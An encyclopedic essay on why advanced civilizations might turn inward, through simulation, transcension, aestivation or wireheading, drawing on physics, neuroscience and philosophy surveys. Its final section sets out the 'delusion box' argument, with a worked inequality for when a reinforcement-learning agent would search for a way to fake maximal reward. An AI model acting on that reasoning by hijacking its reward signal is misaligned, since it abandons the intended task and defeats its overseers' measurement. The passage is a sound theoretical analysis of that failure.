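# Inward-turning futures for advanced civilizations: virtual retreat, transcension and aestivation

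## What it means for a civilization to turn inward

Most speculation about advanced civilizations assumes that they expand, first through their own planetary system, then to the nearer stars, then perhaps across their galaxy. A smaller literature, written mainly by astronomers, philosophers and futurists, describes civilizations that turn inward instead. An inward turn is a lasting shift of a civilization's activity away from expansion in space and towards simulated worlds, very dense computation or dormancy. Nobody has observed any civilization but ours, so the arguments rest on physics, analogies with human behaviour and the apparent emptiness of the sky.

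The most familiar form is virtual retreat, in which most minds move into simulated worlds and lose interest in the one outside. The civilization stops exploring and signalling, but experience continues, along with whatever machinery keeps the simulations running. In *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox*, the evolutionary psychologist Miller (2006) suspects that aliens "just get addicted to computer games". He argues that evolved minds seek the feeling of success by responding to cues that used to go with survival and reproduction, and that technology gets good at supplying the cues alone. Most such species, he suggests, then die out gradually because their pleasures take the time and resources that children needed. Miller thus describes a slow extinction more than a lasting state, and he leaves out how a lasting virtual retreat would maintain its population and power supply.

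Transcension, a term from the futurist John Smart, is another way of turning inward. *The transcension hypothesis* (2012) proposes that advanced civilizations move into ever smaller, denser and more efficient forms of computation until they reach conditions like those of a black hole. They do this to get more computation and learning out of each unit of space, time, energy and matter. Smart expects them to stop spreading through ordinary space and to stop leaking the radio and television signals they gave off when young. He compares the process to the growth of an organism, in which a few outcomes are fixed in advance while most details vary.

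In zoology, aestivation means dormancy through a hot summer. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, applied the word to civilizations that stop nearly all activity, including thought, until the universe has cooled. They would wait because, by the paper's calculation, stored energy could then power up to 10^30 times as much computation. Automatic systems would guard the energy in the meantime. The civilization they describe expands before it goes dormant, taking control of a large volume of space while it is young.

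The forms can overlap. For example, a civilization could run its simulated worlds on very dense computers and switch those computers off for a few hundred billion years. An inward turn also doesn't have to be total, because "inward" describes where most of the activity goes. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, points out that a civilization could keep most of its computing at home and still send cheap probes and archives to nearby stars.

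### The expansion picture

The rival picture starts from the self-replicating probe, an uncrewed craft that reaches another planetary system, mines local material and builds copies of itself, which fly on and do the same. It is also called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann. Each probe that arrives launches several more, so the number of probes grows exponentially, and the builders have to make only the first few themselves.

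Ivliev's figures indicate how much energy and time interstellar settlement would take. A 10 kg probe moving at one per cent of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 4.5 × 10^13 joules, or 12.5 gigawatt-hours. A square kilometre of perfect solar collector at Earth's distance from the Sun would gather that in about nine hours. The probe would cross 100 light-years in 10,000 years and the disc of the Galaxy in ten million, a thousandth of the Galaxy's age. One launch a year for 10,000 years would cover the roughly 10,000 target systems within 100 light-years. If each successful probe built only two or three successors, there would be between a million and a billion outposts after a few million years. The energy figure leaves out braking and the inefficiency of any real engine, but even a hundredfold increase would hardly matter to a civilization with a planet's worth of power. Nobody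 has yet built a machine that works unattended for 10,000 years.

The standard measure of a civilization's power is the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev devised to sort civilizations by their energy use. As writers now use the scale, a Type I civilization commands the power available on a planet (Ivliev takes 10^16 to 10^17 watts), Type II the whole output of a star and Type III that of a galaxy. The energy has to leave again as waste heat, so a Type III civilization should glow in the infrared. The G-HAT survey, which Ivliev cites, searched satellite data for such galaxies and found no obvious case. Writers who look inward use the Barrow scale, which ranks civilizations by the size of the smallest things they can manipulate. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, discusses it through the work of the philosopher Clément Vidal. The scale runs down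 to the Planck length, about 10^-35 metres, and the speed of light doesn't limit progress along it because nothing has to travel far.

Sandberg and colleagues assume that nearly all goals benefit from more resources, which would give most civilizations a reason to climb the Kardashev scale. If value lies in states of the world, such as happy minds or stored knowledge, a civilization can produce more of them with more matter and energy. If value lies in actions, any action with a discernible effect changes the information in the world, which also takes resources. The assumption has exceptions. A civilization with a bounded goal, such as the comfort of a fixed population, can get everything it wants at home, as they concede in a footnote. If value depends on staying in contact, colonies far outside the home supercluster of galaxies add little, because cosmic expansion eventually cuts them off.

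Ivliev argues that even a contented civilization has a reason to expand, because something might destroy its home. Let p be the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that wipes out everything in one place, V the value of surviving it, and c the cost of a modest programme of backups elsewhere. Backups are worthwhile whenever pV > c, and c is tiny. The inequality leaves out the danger from the probes. Ivliev assumes strict limits on copying to prevent it from running away, but it is harder to rule out a colony growing into a rival. Even so, expansion looks like the default, and a civilization needs a reason to stay at home.

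### One civilization or all of them

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between this default and the lack of evidence for other civilizations. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. Ćirković, in *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), sets out the argument's two premises: there are no extraterrestrials in the Solar System, and they have had more than enough time to get here. Estimates of the time needed to colonize the Galaxy range from one million to a hundred million years. Haqq-Misra and Baum, in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), estimate that a frontier advancing at a tenth of the speed of light without a pause would cross most of it in 650,000 years. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and Ćirković cites calculations that the median Earth-like planet in the Galaxy is nearly two billion years older. If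 civilizations are at all common, some of them had a head start many times longer than colonization takes, yet astronomers have found no probes, signals or engineered galaxies.

An inward turn could explain why we see no sign of other civilizations, but only if every civilization turns inward. If all but one retired into simulations, the exception could still fill the Galaxy. Ćirković makes a similar point about nuclear war, which would explain the absence only if every civilization destroyed itself, each for its own local reasons. He considers this reliance on many independent causes the major weakness of such theories.

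Authors differ on how many civilizations turn inward and how completely. Smart used "invariably" in the subtitle of his 2012 paper and classed the civilizations that resist as developmental failures, which he considered statistically very rare. In Centauri Dreams' *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), he wrote that advanced intelligence "may be developmentally-fated" to go inward. Miller says most species will do so, but expects some lineages to resist. Sandberg and colleagues need only some civilizations to aestivate, provided those civilizations came first. Their automatic guards could then stop anyone else within a huge volume from expanding, which would impose the uniformity that other theories attribute to coincidence. They add that civilizations could quite possibly aestivate without ever having expanded, but that this would not help resolve the Fermi paradox. For Haqq-Misra and Baum,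 expansion need only be slow everywhere, not stop completely, if exponential growth is unsustainable.

The silence is therefore poor evidence for the smaller claim, that some civilization turns inward, because an empty galaxy looks the same as a galaxy of recluses. Refuting the universal claim, that they all do, would still leave it possible that one civilization, perhaps ours, turns inward. The universal claim also bears on our own future. Ćirković concludes that, under any solution of this type, whatever stopped all the others will very probably stop us.

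### How long is lasting?

A civilization might stay turned inward forever or only for a very long time. In the theory of random processes, the first case is an absorbing state, which a system has no chance of leaving once it enters. The second is a metastable state, which lasts a long time but which a large enough disturbance can end. Diamond, for example, is metastable at ordinary pressure. Graphite is the stable form of carbon under those conditions, but a diamond will stay unchanged for ages unless it is heated enough.

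Over cosmic times, a very long stay in simulations differs greatly from a permanent one. If a civilization has a constant one-in-a-million chance per century of abandoning its simulations, its average stay is a hundred million years, which is effectively permanent for anyone living there. In general, at a constant rate of λ per year, the average stay is 1/λ years and the chance of still being inside after t years is e^(−λt). In this example, that chance falls to e^(−10), about one in 22,000, after a billion years. Any constant risk, however small, means the civilization will eventually leave. It has a nonzero chance of staying forever only if the risk keeps falling fast enough for its sum over all future time to be finite.

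Three questions help to tell which kind of state an inward turn would be.

The blog post *Authenticity and the Fermi paradox* describes hypothetical minds that reprogram their own goals, step by step, until the probability that they will ever want to leave their retreat is zero. If every mind did this and the reprogramming never went wrong, the retreat would be absorbing in the strict sense, at least as far as motive goes.

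People in an inward-turned civilization who want to leave can do so only if they still have bodies or robots, factories, knowledge of the outside and some control over the machines that run their world. Ćirković mentions global totalitarianism as a possible route to permanent stasis, and it could work by taking these things away from people who still want to leave.

Can outsiders force a change? A neighbour that wants the civilization's matter need not consult the residents.

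A civilization needs both the motive and the ability to leave an inward-turned state on its own, so it cannot do so if it permanently loses either one. Even then, the state is absorbing only if nothing outside can end it. Aestivators, by contrast, plan to leave, and the danger for them is that they will have lost the motive or the ability to wake when the time comes.

### What a computation costs

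All three forms are easiest to picture with minds that run on computers. Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a person into software, in which a scan records the brain in enough detail for a computer to reproduce its workings, including memories and character. Nobody can do this for a human brain, and philosophers dispute whether the result would be conscious or would be the same person. Such a mind could run faster or slower depending on the clock speed of its hardware, or pause altogether.

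Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, sets a minimum on the energy such a mind must use to erase information. Erasing one bit into surroundings at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) derives this as follows. A memory of N random bits has an entropy of Nk ln 2. Resetting them all to zero removes that entropy from the memory, and since total entropy cannot fall, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. Raising the entropy of a body at temperature T by ΔS takes heat TΔS, so the reset takes at least NkT ln 2, which must come from a store of useful energy. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit. At 2.7 kelvin, the present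 temperature of the microwave radiation that fills the sky, it is about 2.6 × 10^-23 joules, roughly 110 times less.

The minimum energy requirement applies to erasing information, not to all computation. An ordinary AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so the input can't be recovered from a 0, and losing that information uses energy. A reversible computer takes only steps that it can also run backwards. It can perform any computation by keeping every intermediate result, copying out the answer, then retracing its steps to its starting state. In principle, only setting up the input and writing the answer require energy.

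Driving a step forward in a finite time τ also produces entropy in proportion to 1/τ, which Bennett and colleagues call friction. Going slower reduces friction but gives errors more time to accumulate, so the total entropy per step is something like a/τ + bτ, where a and b depend on the hardware. Slowing down therefore helps only until τ = √(a/b), where the total is lowest.

Errors also prevent any civilization from avoiding erasure altogether. Heat can knock a stored bit over the energy barrier that holds it in place, with a probability proportional to e^(−E/kT) for a barrier of height E, and quantum tunnelling can take it through the barrier even at low temperatures. An error-correcting code stores information redundantly so that the machine can identify a flipped bit and flip it back. But the record of which bit flipped is new, random information that has to be stored somewhere. Moving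 it to a spare bit only delays the erasure, because the spares run out and resetting one takes as much energy as any other erasure. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that even a civilization at the limits of physics has to use some resources and will eventually run out.

Strictly speaking, a civilization uses up negentropy when it erases errors. Negentropy is the gap between a system's entropy S and the maximum entropy S_max it could have at the same energy. According to Bennett and colleagues, erasing one bit of error takes one bit of negentropy, so a store of matter can support (S_max − S)/(k ln 2) erasures. Take two metal blocks, each with a heat capacity of 1,000 joules per kelvin, one at 400 kelvin and the other at 200. An ideal engine running between them can power a bit-eraser that dumps its entropy into the colder block, until both blocks reach 300 kelvin. Their entropy has then risen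 by 1,000 × ln(300²/(400 × 200)), or about 118 joules per kelvin, which is enough for about 1.2 × 10^25 erasures regardless of the temperature of the sky.

Whether a civilization gains by waiting for the universe to cool depends on where it can put its waste entropy. In either case, more matter that has not reached equilibrium would let it erase more bits, so even a civilization that cared only about its own simulations would have a use for other civilizations' stars.

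## Why a civilization might prefer simulated worlds

Writers who expect virtual retreat usually argue that people will spend more of their lives in simulated worlds as these get cheaper and better, because a walk on another planet will still be dangerous, uncomfortable and far away. In this account, ambitious people follow because the audiences, money and interesting problems are in the simulations. Projects in the physical world lose workers, funds and political support until nobody launches them.

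Each link in this chain needs its own support. People could love simulated worlds and still pay for a space programme.

### Lem's phantomatics

In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem described virtual reality, which he called phantomatics, long before anyone could build it. In his first example, engineers record the signals in all the nerves of a man smelling a rose on a veranda, then play them back while he lies in a dark bath. He sees the garden again, but if he tries to get up, the recording carries on as though he were still sitting there. Lem doesn't count this as phantomatics, because the information flows only one way, as it does in a film. A phantomatic machine also reads the commands the brain sends to the muscles and adjusts the incoming signals at once, so if the man turns his head, he sees the back of the room. The machine stores facts about the setting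 and works out the rest as needed, so it doesn't have to store every possible event in advance.

In Lem's strict sense, phantomatics also has no exit that the person can recognize. A customer who remembers taking off the electrodes and walking home may still be in the programme. Lem considers testing this with a hundred squats, which should tire a real body, but an advanced machine could imitate the breathlessness by adding carbon dioxide to the customer's air. A private detail makes a better test, such as a desk drawer that always sticks. If the drawer opens smoothly, he is probably still in the simulation, although a carpenter may have mended it. Lem concludes that the customer can become fairly sure but never certain. The drawer test also depends on a memory of the outside, which people born in a simulation would not have. A population could therefore lose interest in the outside because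 nobody knew it was there.

Lem nevertheless thought that no civilization could retreat completely. If everyone entered the machines, work in the real world would stop. Automatic feeding could keep the bodies alive, but the civilization would end with that generation, in what he called "a kind of pleasant suicide". He thought this self-destruction made complete retreat impossible, but people can drift into an outcome that none of them would choose. He also assumed that each person would be alone in a private vision, whereas online games have since put millions of people into shared worlds.

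Lem's remark about authenticity has lasted better. He observed that art lovers will give up almost anything for a real van Gogh, even if only experts can tell it from a copy, and he expected the same craving to leave people dissatisfied with perfect illusions. The philosopher Robert Nozick later appealed to the same preference in his experience machine, a thought experiment about plugging into an illusion for life. Looking back on the book, Lem compared it to a climbing guide, whose author doesn't claim that every climber must reach every peak. He meant that he was describing what civilizations could do, without predicting that all of them would do it.

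### Miller's Great Temptation

Miller expects the drift that Lem ruled out, largely because imitations of success are easier to obtain than real success. Soda is cheaper than fresh juice, watching *Friends* takes less effort than having friends, and filming the colonization of the galaxy is far easier than colonizing it. He also argues that the imitations improve much faster than our psychological resistance to them. He calls the result the Great Temptation, and suspects that every intelligent species goes through a period of it.

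He thought in 2006 that talent and invention were already moving toward virtual entertainment. Graduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he wrote, were applying to design games for Electronic Arts instead of rockets for NASA. Around 1900, inventors had mostly worked on physical things such as cars, aeroplanes and vacuum cleaners. By 2005, the companies that received the most patents were usually electronics firms such as IBM, Canon, Intel and Sony, and Boeing and Toyota were not in the top ten. This is weak evidence, because he gave no figures for the graduates, and chips and computers run factories and spacecraft as well as games, so a count of patents by company is a poor measure of how much invention goes into entertainment.

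One of Miller's arguments works against his own explanation of the silent sky. If personality is partly heritable, some lineages will resist the temptation better than others and have more children. Their descendants will evolve more self-control and a horror of virtual entertainment, drugs and contraception. Miller predicts that in the end these "practical-minded breeders will inherit the earth," and he thinks the process has begun. He says Christian and Muslim fundamentalists and anti-consumerism activists understand the temptation best.

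People who resist the simulations could grow from 1 per cent of a population to a majority in about two centuries. Suppose they raise three children per couple while everyone else averages 1.5. The resisters multiply by 1.5 in each generation and the others by 0.75, so the ratio between the two groups doubles each time, rising from 1 to 99 at the start to above 1 to 1 in the seventh generation. The result depends on children keeping their parents' habits. If more than a third of the resisters' children leave for the simulations in each generation, the resisting group shrinks too.

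Two centuries, or even two hundred centuries, is very short compared with the head start that older civilizations should have had. Miller's mechanism could therefore leave a planet without explorers for a while, but it can't easily explain an empty galaxy unless nearly all species die out before their resisters take over. Miller imagines the resisters inheriting a few other planets and eventually meeting one another, though the environmental stewardship he expects them to value might instead keep them at home.

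### What video games have done to working hours

Economists have measured a small version of the competition between simulated worlds and outside work. *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (Aguiar, Bils and colleagues, 2021) uses data from the American Time Use Survey, in which respondents report everything they did the previous day. Men aged 21 to 30 spent an average of 3.3 hours a week on recreational computing in 2004–2007 and 6.1 hours in 2014–2017. Video games made up 1.8 hours of the increase. Over the same period, these men's paid work fell from 38.4 to 36.6 hours a week. Men aged 31 to 55 spent 2.1 hours a week on recreational computing in both periods, and their paid work fell by only half an hour.

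These averages can't show which change caused the other, because a man who loses his job has more time to play. Aguiar and colleagues therefore compared groups of men whose total leisure had changed by different amounts, depending on their industry, education and region. They assumed that the job market, not a taste for games, caused these differences. In their main estimate, young men who got 1 per cent more leisure spent about 2.5 per cent more time on computing, although another version gives only 1.5 per cent. On the main estimate, extra leisure explains 22 log points of a 60-log-point rise in computing time. They attribute the other 38 to better games and online services.

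Finally, Aguiar and colleagues estimated how much more attractive free time had become and how far that would reduce work. They calculated a fall of 2.2 per cent in young men's paid hours, nearly half of the total decline. In an earlier working paper, they had estimated the effect at between 1.5 and 3.0 per cent.

For a man working 38.4 hours, 2.2 per cent is about 50 minutes a week. That supports the claim that people spend more time in simulated worlds as those worlds improve, and that some of the time comes out of work. Some also came from television and film, which the young men watched for 1.6 fewer hours. Better computer leisure didn't reduce work among older men, and reduced it much less among women. The economists couldn't test whether games are habit-forming, a question that matters a good deal to Miller.

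The study's results are very hard to extend to a whole civilization. It covers a decade of games on ordinary screens in one country, and a perfect simulation might have a much larger effect. But working hours are a poor measure of interest in the outside world. A society could halve its working week and still build telescopes, particularly if machines did most of the work.

### Retreat without bodies

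Lem's objection and Miller's slow extinction both depend on bodies that must eat and have children. Mind uploading would remove the need for such bodies, and Larrey and Puleio (2022) base their thesis of "virtual escapism" on it in *Transhumanism in a cosmic perspective*. They suppose that a civilization passes through a singularity, a hypothetical period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms life irreversibly. Its members then upload themselves and move permanently into simulations, for convenience or survival. Only a few centuries might separate the first interstellar flight from the end of bodily life, so astronomers would have little chance of detecting a civilization while it was still transmitting.

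This version of virtual retreat could last, since software needn't age and can be backed up. It still needs power and working hardware, so someone or something has to maintain the machines.

Larrey and Puleio admit that the thesis comes close to science fiction, and their argument that it applies universally is weak. They appeal to evolutionary convergence, in which separate lineages arrive at the same solution, as birds, bats and insects did with wings. Convergence shows that a useful design can appear more than once, but not that every lineage adopts it, and many animals never evolved wings.

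A single self-replicating probe, launched within the window of a few centuries before its builders lost interest, could go on settling the Galaxy after they had all retreated into simulations. Virtual escapism can therefore explain the silence only if no civilization launches such a probe in that time, or if every probe launched fails.

Uploading would also make expansion easier. Larrey and Puleio list travel at the speed of light as a pattern of information among its possible benefits, and say it would be convenient for large-scale colonization. A probe would first have to carry a receiver to the destination, but settlers could then follow by radio or laser. The same technology that makes a permanent retreat possible would remove the need for the food, air and living space that make a crewed starship so heavy.

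### The price of a starship in simulated lives

Interstellar travel uses so much energy that a civilization might well prefer to run simulated minds at home, at least on a first estimate. A ship of 1,000 tonnes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light has a kinetic energy, ½mv², of ½ × 10^6 kg × (3 × 10^7 m/s)², or 4.5 × 10^20 joules. Nobody knows how much power a simulated mind would need, but at 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain, it would use about 6.3 × 10^8 joules a year. The ship's energy would then support about 7 × 10^11 person-years of simulated life, enough for eight billion people to live for nearly 90 years.

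The civilization doesn't face that choice, because it can send something smaller. At a given speed, kinetic energy is proportional to mass, so a 1 kg probe needs 4.5 × 10^14 joules, a millionth of what the ship needs. Eight billion simulated minds, using 160 gigawatts in total, would consume that much energy in 47 minutes. If a self-replicating factory won't fit into a kilogram, a one-tonne probe would still need only about a month's worth of the minds' energy. Braking and engine losses would have to multiply the energy needed thousands of times before a civilization of this size had to give up much to send a probe.

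Making simulation more efficient doesn't increase the energy needed for expansion, although a subtler form of the energy argument implies that it does. Suppose engineers cut the power of a simulated mind from 20 watts to 0.02. The energy needed for the 1,000-tonne ship could then support a thousand times as many years of simulated life, so the voyage would seem to require a thousand times the sacrifice when measured in those years. But the ship would need exactly as many joules as before, and the civilization would have far more to spare.

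The change in the energy needed for travel relative to simulation would matter most to a civilization that wanted as many simulated years as possible, but such a civilization also has the best reason to go to other stars. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts. Collectors that caught a billionth of the light of a similar star would gather the launch energy of the 1 kg probe in about a millisecond. The extra minds would have to live near that star, so the people at home would gain little comfort from them. A civilization that cares only about the comfort of the people at home may well stay there, but the launch energy is unlikely to be the reason.

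### Living inside and caring about the outside

People living in a simulation can still care about the world outside it. Simulated scientists could work with data from real telescopes and control real laboratories, much as astronomers today operate spacecraft remotely. They could also watch for asteroids, defend their computers and design probes. Lem even expected phantomatics to help explorers, since a starship's crew could spend the years-long journey crossing simulated lands and oceans or studying under famous professors.

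Simulated people would also have a practical interest in the outside, because a power failure would end their world. They could leave an automated system to maintain and defend the machines, which would let most residents forget about the outside without forcing anyone to. Minds that ran much faster than ours might lose patience with a century-long voyage, which would seem far longer to them, but they could launch a probe and do other things while it traveled.

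A civilization could expand even if the vast majority of its residents were content and never thought about space. In a population of eight billion, suppose one person in ten thousand cares about other stars and gives up a tenth of their 20 watts of power. In about nine years, those 800,000 people would save enough energy to launch a 1 kg probe. They would need more energy to build the probe and its launcher, and they would need permission to use the factories. The civilization would stay home only if almost everyone with access to a launcher were indifferent, or if the majority stopped the rest from using it.

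## Locking in pleasure: wireheading on the scale of a civilization

Wireheading means obtaining pleasure or reward by acting directly on the mechanism that produces it, without the achievements that normally lead to it. The term comes from experiments that ran wires into rats' brains. People in a simulated world usually still have to do something to enjoy it, even if they only have to win a game, but wireheading removes that requirement. A civilization that wireheaded all its members might end up in hedonic lock-in, where it has secured constant pleasure and lost the motive or means to change. It would be even less interested in the outside world than one that merely preferred its simulations. But it might still expand, because some kinds of wireheading give a civilization strong reasons to take its neighbours' stars.

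### What the rats were doing

In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) described rats that could press a lever to send a brief current into their own brains. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, just above the hypothalamus, pressed at a rate of 1,920 times an hour, according to The Conversation's *Drugs, robots and the pursuit of pleasure*. The experimenters also disconnected the lever for half an hour to see whether pressing fell, according to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*. Olds later recalled that a rat without current pressed about seven more times and went to sleep (quoted in HedWeb's *James Olds*).

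The strength of the compulsion depended on where the electrode was. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, recorded up to 7,000 presses an hour at one site in the midbrain. A rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. To reach the lever, well-fed rats endured more painful foot shocks than rats that hadn't eaten for a day endured to reach food. But at some sites the rats could get enough. One rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session, and only about 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had the lever all day.

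Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) point out in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* that Olds and Milner couldn't have measured whether their rats pressed a lever until they starved, as the popular story claims, because they killed the rats to examine their brains. Another experimenter, Routtenberg, had rats that did starve themselves in the 1960s, but he recorded only weight loss because he needed them alive at the end.

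Very few people have been able to stimulate their own brains as the rats did. In the 1960s, Robert Heath let patients with implanted electrodes stimulate themselves, and they reported extreme pleasure and an overwhelming urge to repeat it. Turchin and Denkenberger quote a 1986 case report about a woman whose electrode, implanted to treat intractable pain, also produced erotic sensations. She used it all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed an ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her family to limit her access, then demanded the device back.

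People can use something compulsively without enjoying it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting", a reward's pull on behaviour, from "liking", the enjoyment of having it. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, he recalls that until the late 1980s he and his colleagues assumed that the two always went together and that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Their experiments with food changed their minds. According to the review *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, raising a rat's dopamine makes it run more eagerly towards something sweet and work harder for food, but doesn't reliably change its "liking" reactions, such as licking its lips. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* argues that in addiction, "wanting" a drug grows while "liking" it may stay the same.

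A population that never stopped pressing its levers might therefore be in bliss, or it might crave the stimulation without enjoying it. Engineers who measured success by how often people pressed the levers couldn't tell the difference.

### How pleasure could become permanent

To lock in pleasure, a civilization would have to make three changes. It would detach pleasure from outcomes, so that people feel good whatever happens, edit their preferences so that they approve of this, and then remove their wish to review the edit. Stimulation alone wouldn't be enough, since Olds's rat stopped pressing the lever soon after the current was turned off.

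In a simple model, people reconsider their way of life r times a century, with a chance q each time that they decide to leave it, so they leave at an average rate of rq per century. Editing their preferences lowers q, which lengthens the stay. Removing their wish to reconsider makes r zero, so they never leave by choice.

People can still want to stop after their pleasure is detached from outcomes. The woman in the 1986 report wanted to stop at least some of the time, but she was less able to, and she needed her family to take the device away. A whole civilization in her condition would have nobody outside it to do the same. It would also lose its practical skills through neglect, because people who feel wonderful even when the power fails have no urge to repair the generator. Turchin and Denkenberger nevertheless consider it very unlikely that such technology alone would cause human extinction.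 Most people avoid hard drugs even though they know about them and could get them. Turchin and Denkenberger worry more about a method that spreads as pure knowledge, is easy to use and looks harmless until most people have adopted it.

There is little evidence that anyone could edit preferences as thoroughly as lock-in requires. Heath tried to change a gay man's sexual orientation by associating brain stimulation with heterosexual stimuli. He convinced himself that it had worked, but there is no evidence that it did. Brain stimulation can create desires by accident, though. *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* mentions binge eating as a possible side effect in patients with Parkinson's disease. But making someone approve of their whole way of life would require far more than giving them an appetite. Even people who did approve could change their minds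 if they learned something new, and could act on it if they had kept their tools.

Once nobody wants to review the edit, the motive to leave is gone, as it is for the self-reprogramming minds in *Authenticity and the Fermi paradox*. The civilization could still have working factories and rockets for a billion years, but nobody would want to use them.

People might take this last step willingly. By their edited values, a review that led them to leave would be a mistake, so abolishing reviews looks like a safety measure. The best time to object is therefore before the editing, while people still judge it by their old values. After the editing, they would still have one reason to keep some kind of inspection, since the edit or the power supply might be faulty, but they could leave that job to automated custodians.

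### Would people choose it?

Robert Nozick's experience machine, introduced in 1974, is the standard test of whether people want anything besides pleasant experiences. The customer floats in a tank while scientists stimulate his brain so that he feels as if he is writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life. He expected most people to refuse and took this as evidence against hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good for us in itself.

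Most people do refuse to plug in. Weijers, in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), put Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 preferred reality. Some of them may have chosen it only out of status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. To test for this bias, De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked students to imagine that they were already in a machine and could unplug. He described the life outside differently to different groups of 24. Only three students chose to unplug when that life was in a maximum-security prison, and 12 did when it was the life of a millionaire artist in Monaco.

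The prison result is little evidence of bias, because a person who values reality may still prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell. The Monaco result is harder to explain if people care about both reality and pleasure, since Monaco offered both. The philosopher Basil Smith replied that respondents who left would also lose everyone they knew, which is a rational reason to stay. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain people's reluctance to plug in.

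Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. This time 54.5 per cent recommended the machine. (The sample was 77 according to Weijers's notes, but 82 according to others.) Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that people who value reality could still give it up for a much happier life. He rewrote the story so that both lives were equally happy, and 73 of his 81 participants chose the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes his study as badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, as a hedonist would. But he also asked for explanations, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference.

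*There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019) reports the survey most relevant to a retreat by a whole society, conducted online in the United States. Of 140 people, 42 per cent said that they should accept a permanent place in a machine. Weijers told another 101 that all their family and friends had already gone into separate machines and that they would never meet again, and 68 per cent of this group said that they should accept. Each departure could therefore encourage others by making the outside lonelier for those who remain. The other 32 per cent refused, and a third of a civilization would be enough to run a space programme. Weijers also told everyone to ignore the effects on other people, which few parents would do in a real decision.

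Hedonists can accept all of these figures. Most people want wealth, but that doesn't prove wealth is good in itself, and the same goes for reality. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein suggests that our desire for reality was shaped by the pursuit of pleasure. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that even when two lives are equally happy, people favour the real one for moral reasons, because a real life can help others. Weijers also found that about a third of those who refused Nozick's machine did so for reasons the story rules out, such as a fear that it would break down. Hedonists may fairly discount that fear when discussing what is good for us, but a civilization deciding whether to plug in should take it seriously.

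People object less to artificial pleasure when it doesn't change what they perceive. The encyclopedia reports that the share of people choosing pleasure rose from 29 to 53 per cent when Hindriks and Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill that changes only how people feel. A civilization might therefore approach hedonic lock-in through steadily better mood drugs, without anyone deciding to leave reality.

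### Pleasure that still carries information

The philosopher David Pearce wants to abolish suffering without making pleasure constant. He proposes redesigning the brain so that people experience gradients of well-being. Everything would feel good, but some things would feel better than others, and these differences would still guide behaviour. For instance, touching a hot stove would feel less good than pulling away from it.

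This could work because choices depend on differences in how the options are expected to feel. Suppose a person expects a series of feelings r₁, r₂, r₃, … and gives each one γ times the weight of the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1. Adding a constant c to every feeling adds c/(1 − γ) to the total for every course of action, so the best action stays the best. If engineers set every feeling to a maximum M, every course of action totals M/(1 − γ), and exploring is worth no more than lying still.

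The sum assumes that the feelings go on forever, but a person who could die would have a reason to stay alive even in constant bliss, provided they could still plan. If brains have a maximum level of pleasure, the engineers would also have to squeeze the old range of feelings into a narrow band near the top. If the gap between two feelings shrinks to a tenth of its size while random variation stays the same, a person needs about a hundred times as many trials to tell reliably which action is better.

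In *Wireheading Done Right*, Gómez-Emilsson (2016) defines wireheads as beings who have changed their reward architecture to be happy all the time, and complains that people use wireheads to dismiss hedonism without considering the best case for wireheading. Pearce's people fit that definition, but their pleasure still varies with what happens to them, so they could notice a failing power plant, repair it and learn from the accident. Nothing in the proposal would stop them from leaving home or reconsidering the whole arrangement, although they would probably see little reason to bring back misery.

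### Programs that take the reward without the task

Wireheading has a precise counterpart in artificial intelligence. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a number its designers intend to measure success. In 2011, the computer scientists Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined giving such an agent a delusion box, which can replace its observations with any others, including those of a perfect score. Bill Hibbard described their argument in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). The box supplies a constant reward of 1, while acting without it earns a lower average, so an agent that maximizes reward will use the box.

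If the agent plans far enough ahead, it will look for the box even if it doubts that there is one. In a simplified case, honest work brings an average reward of a per step, the search takes n steps without reward, and the agent plans over m steps. If the box exists with probability P, the search is worthwhile when P(m − n)(1 − a) > na. With a = 0.9, n = 1,000 and only a 1 per cent chance that the box exists, the agent should search if it plans more than 901,000 steps ahead.

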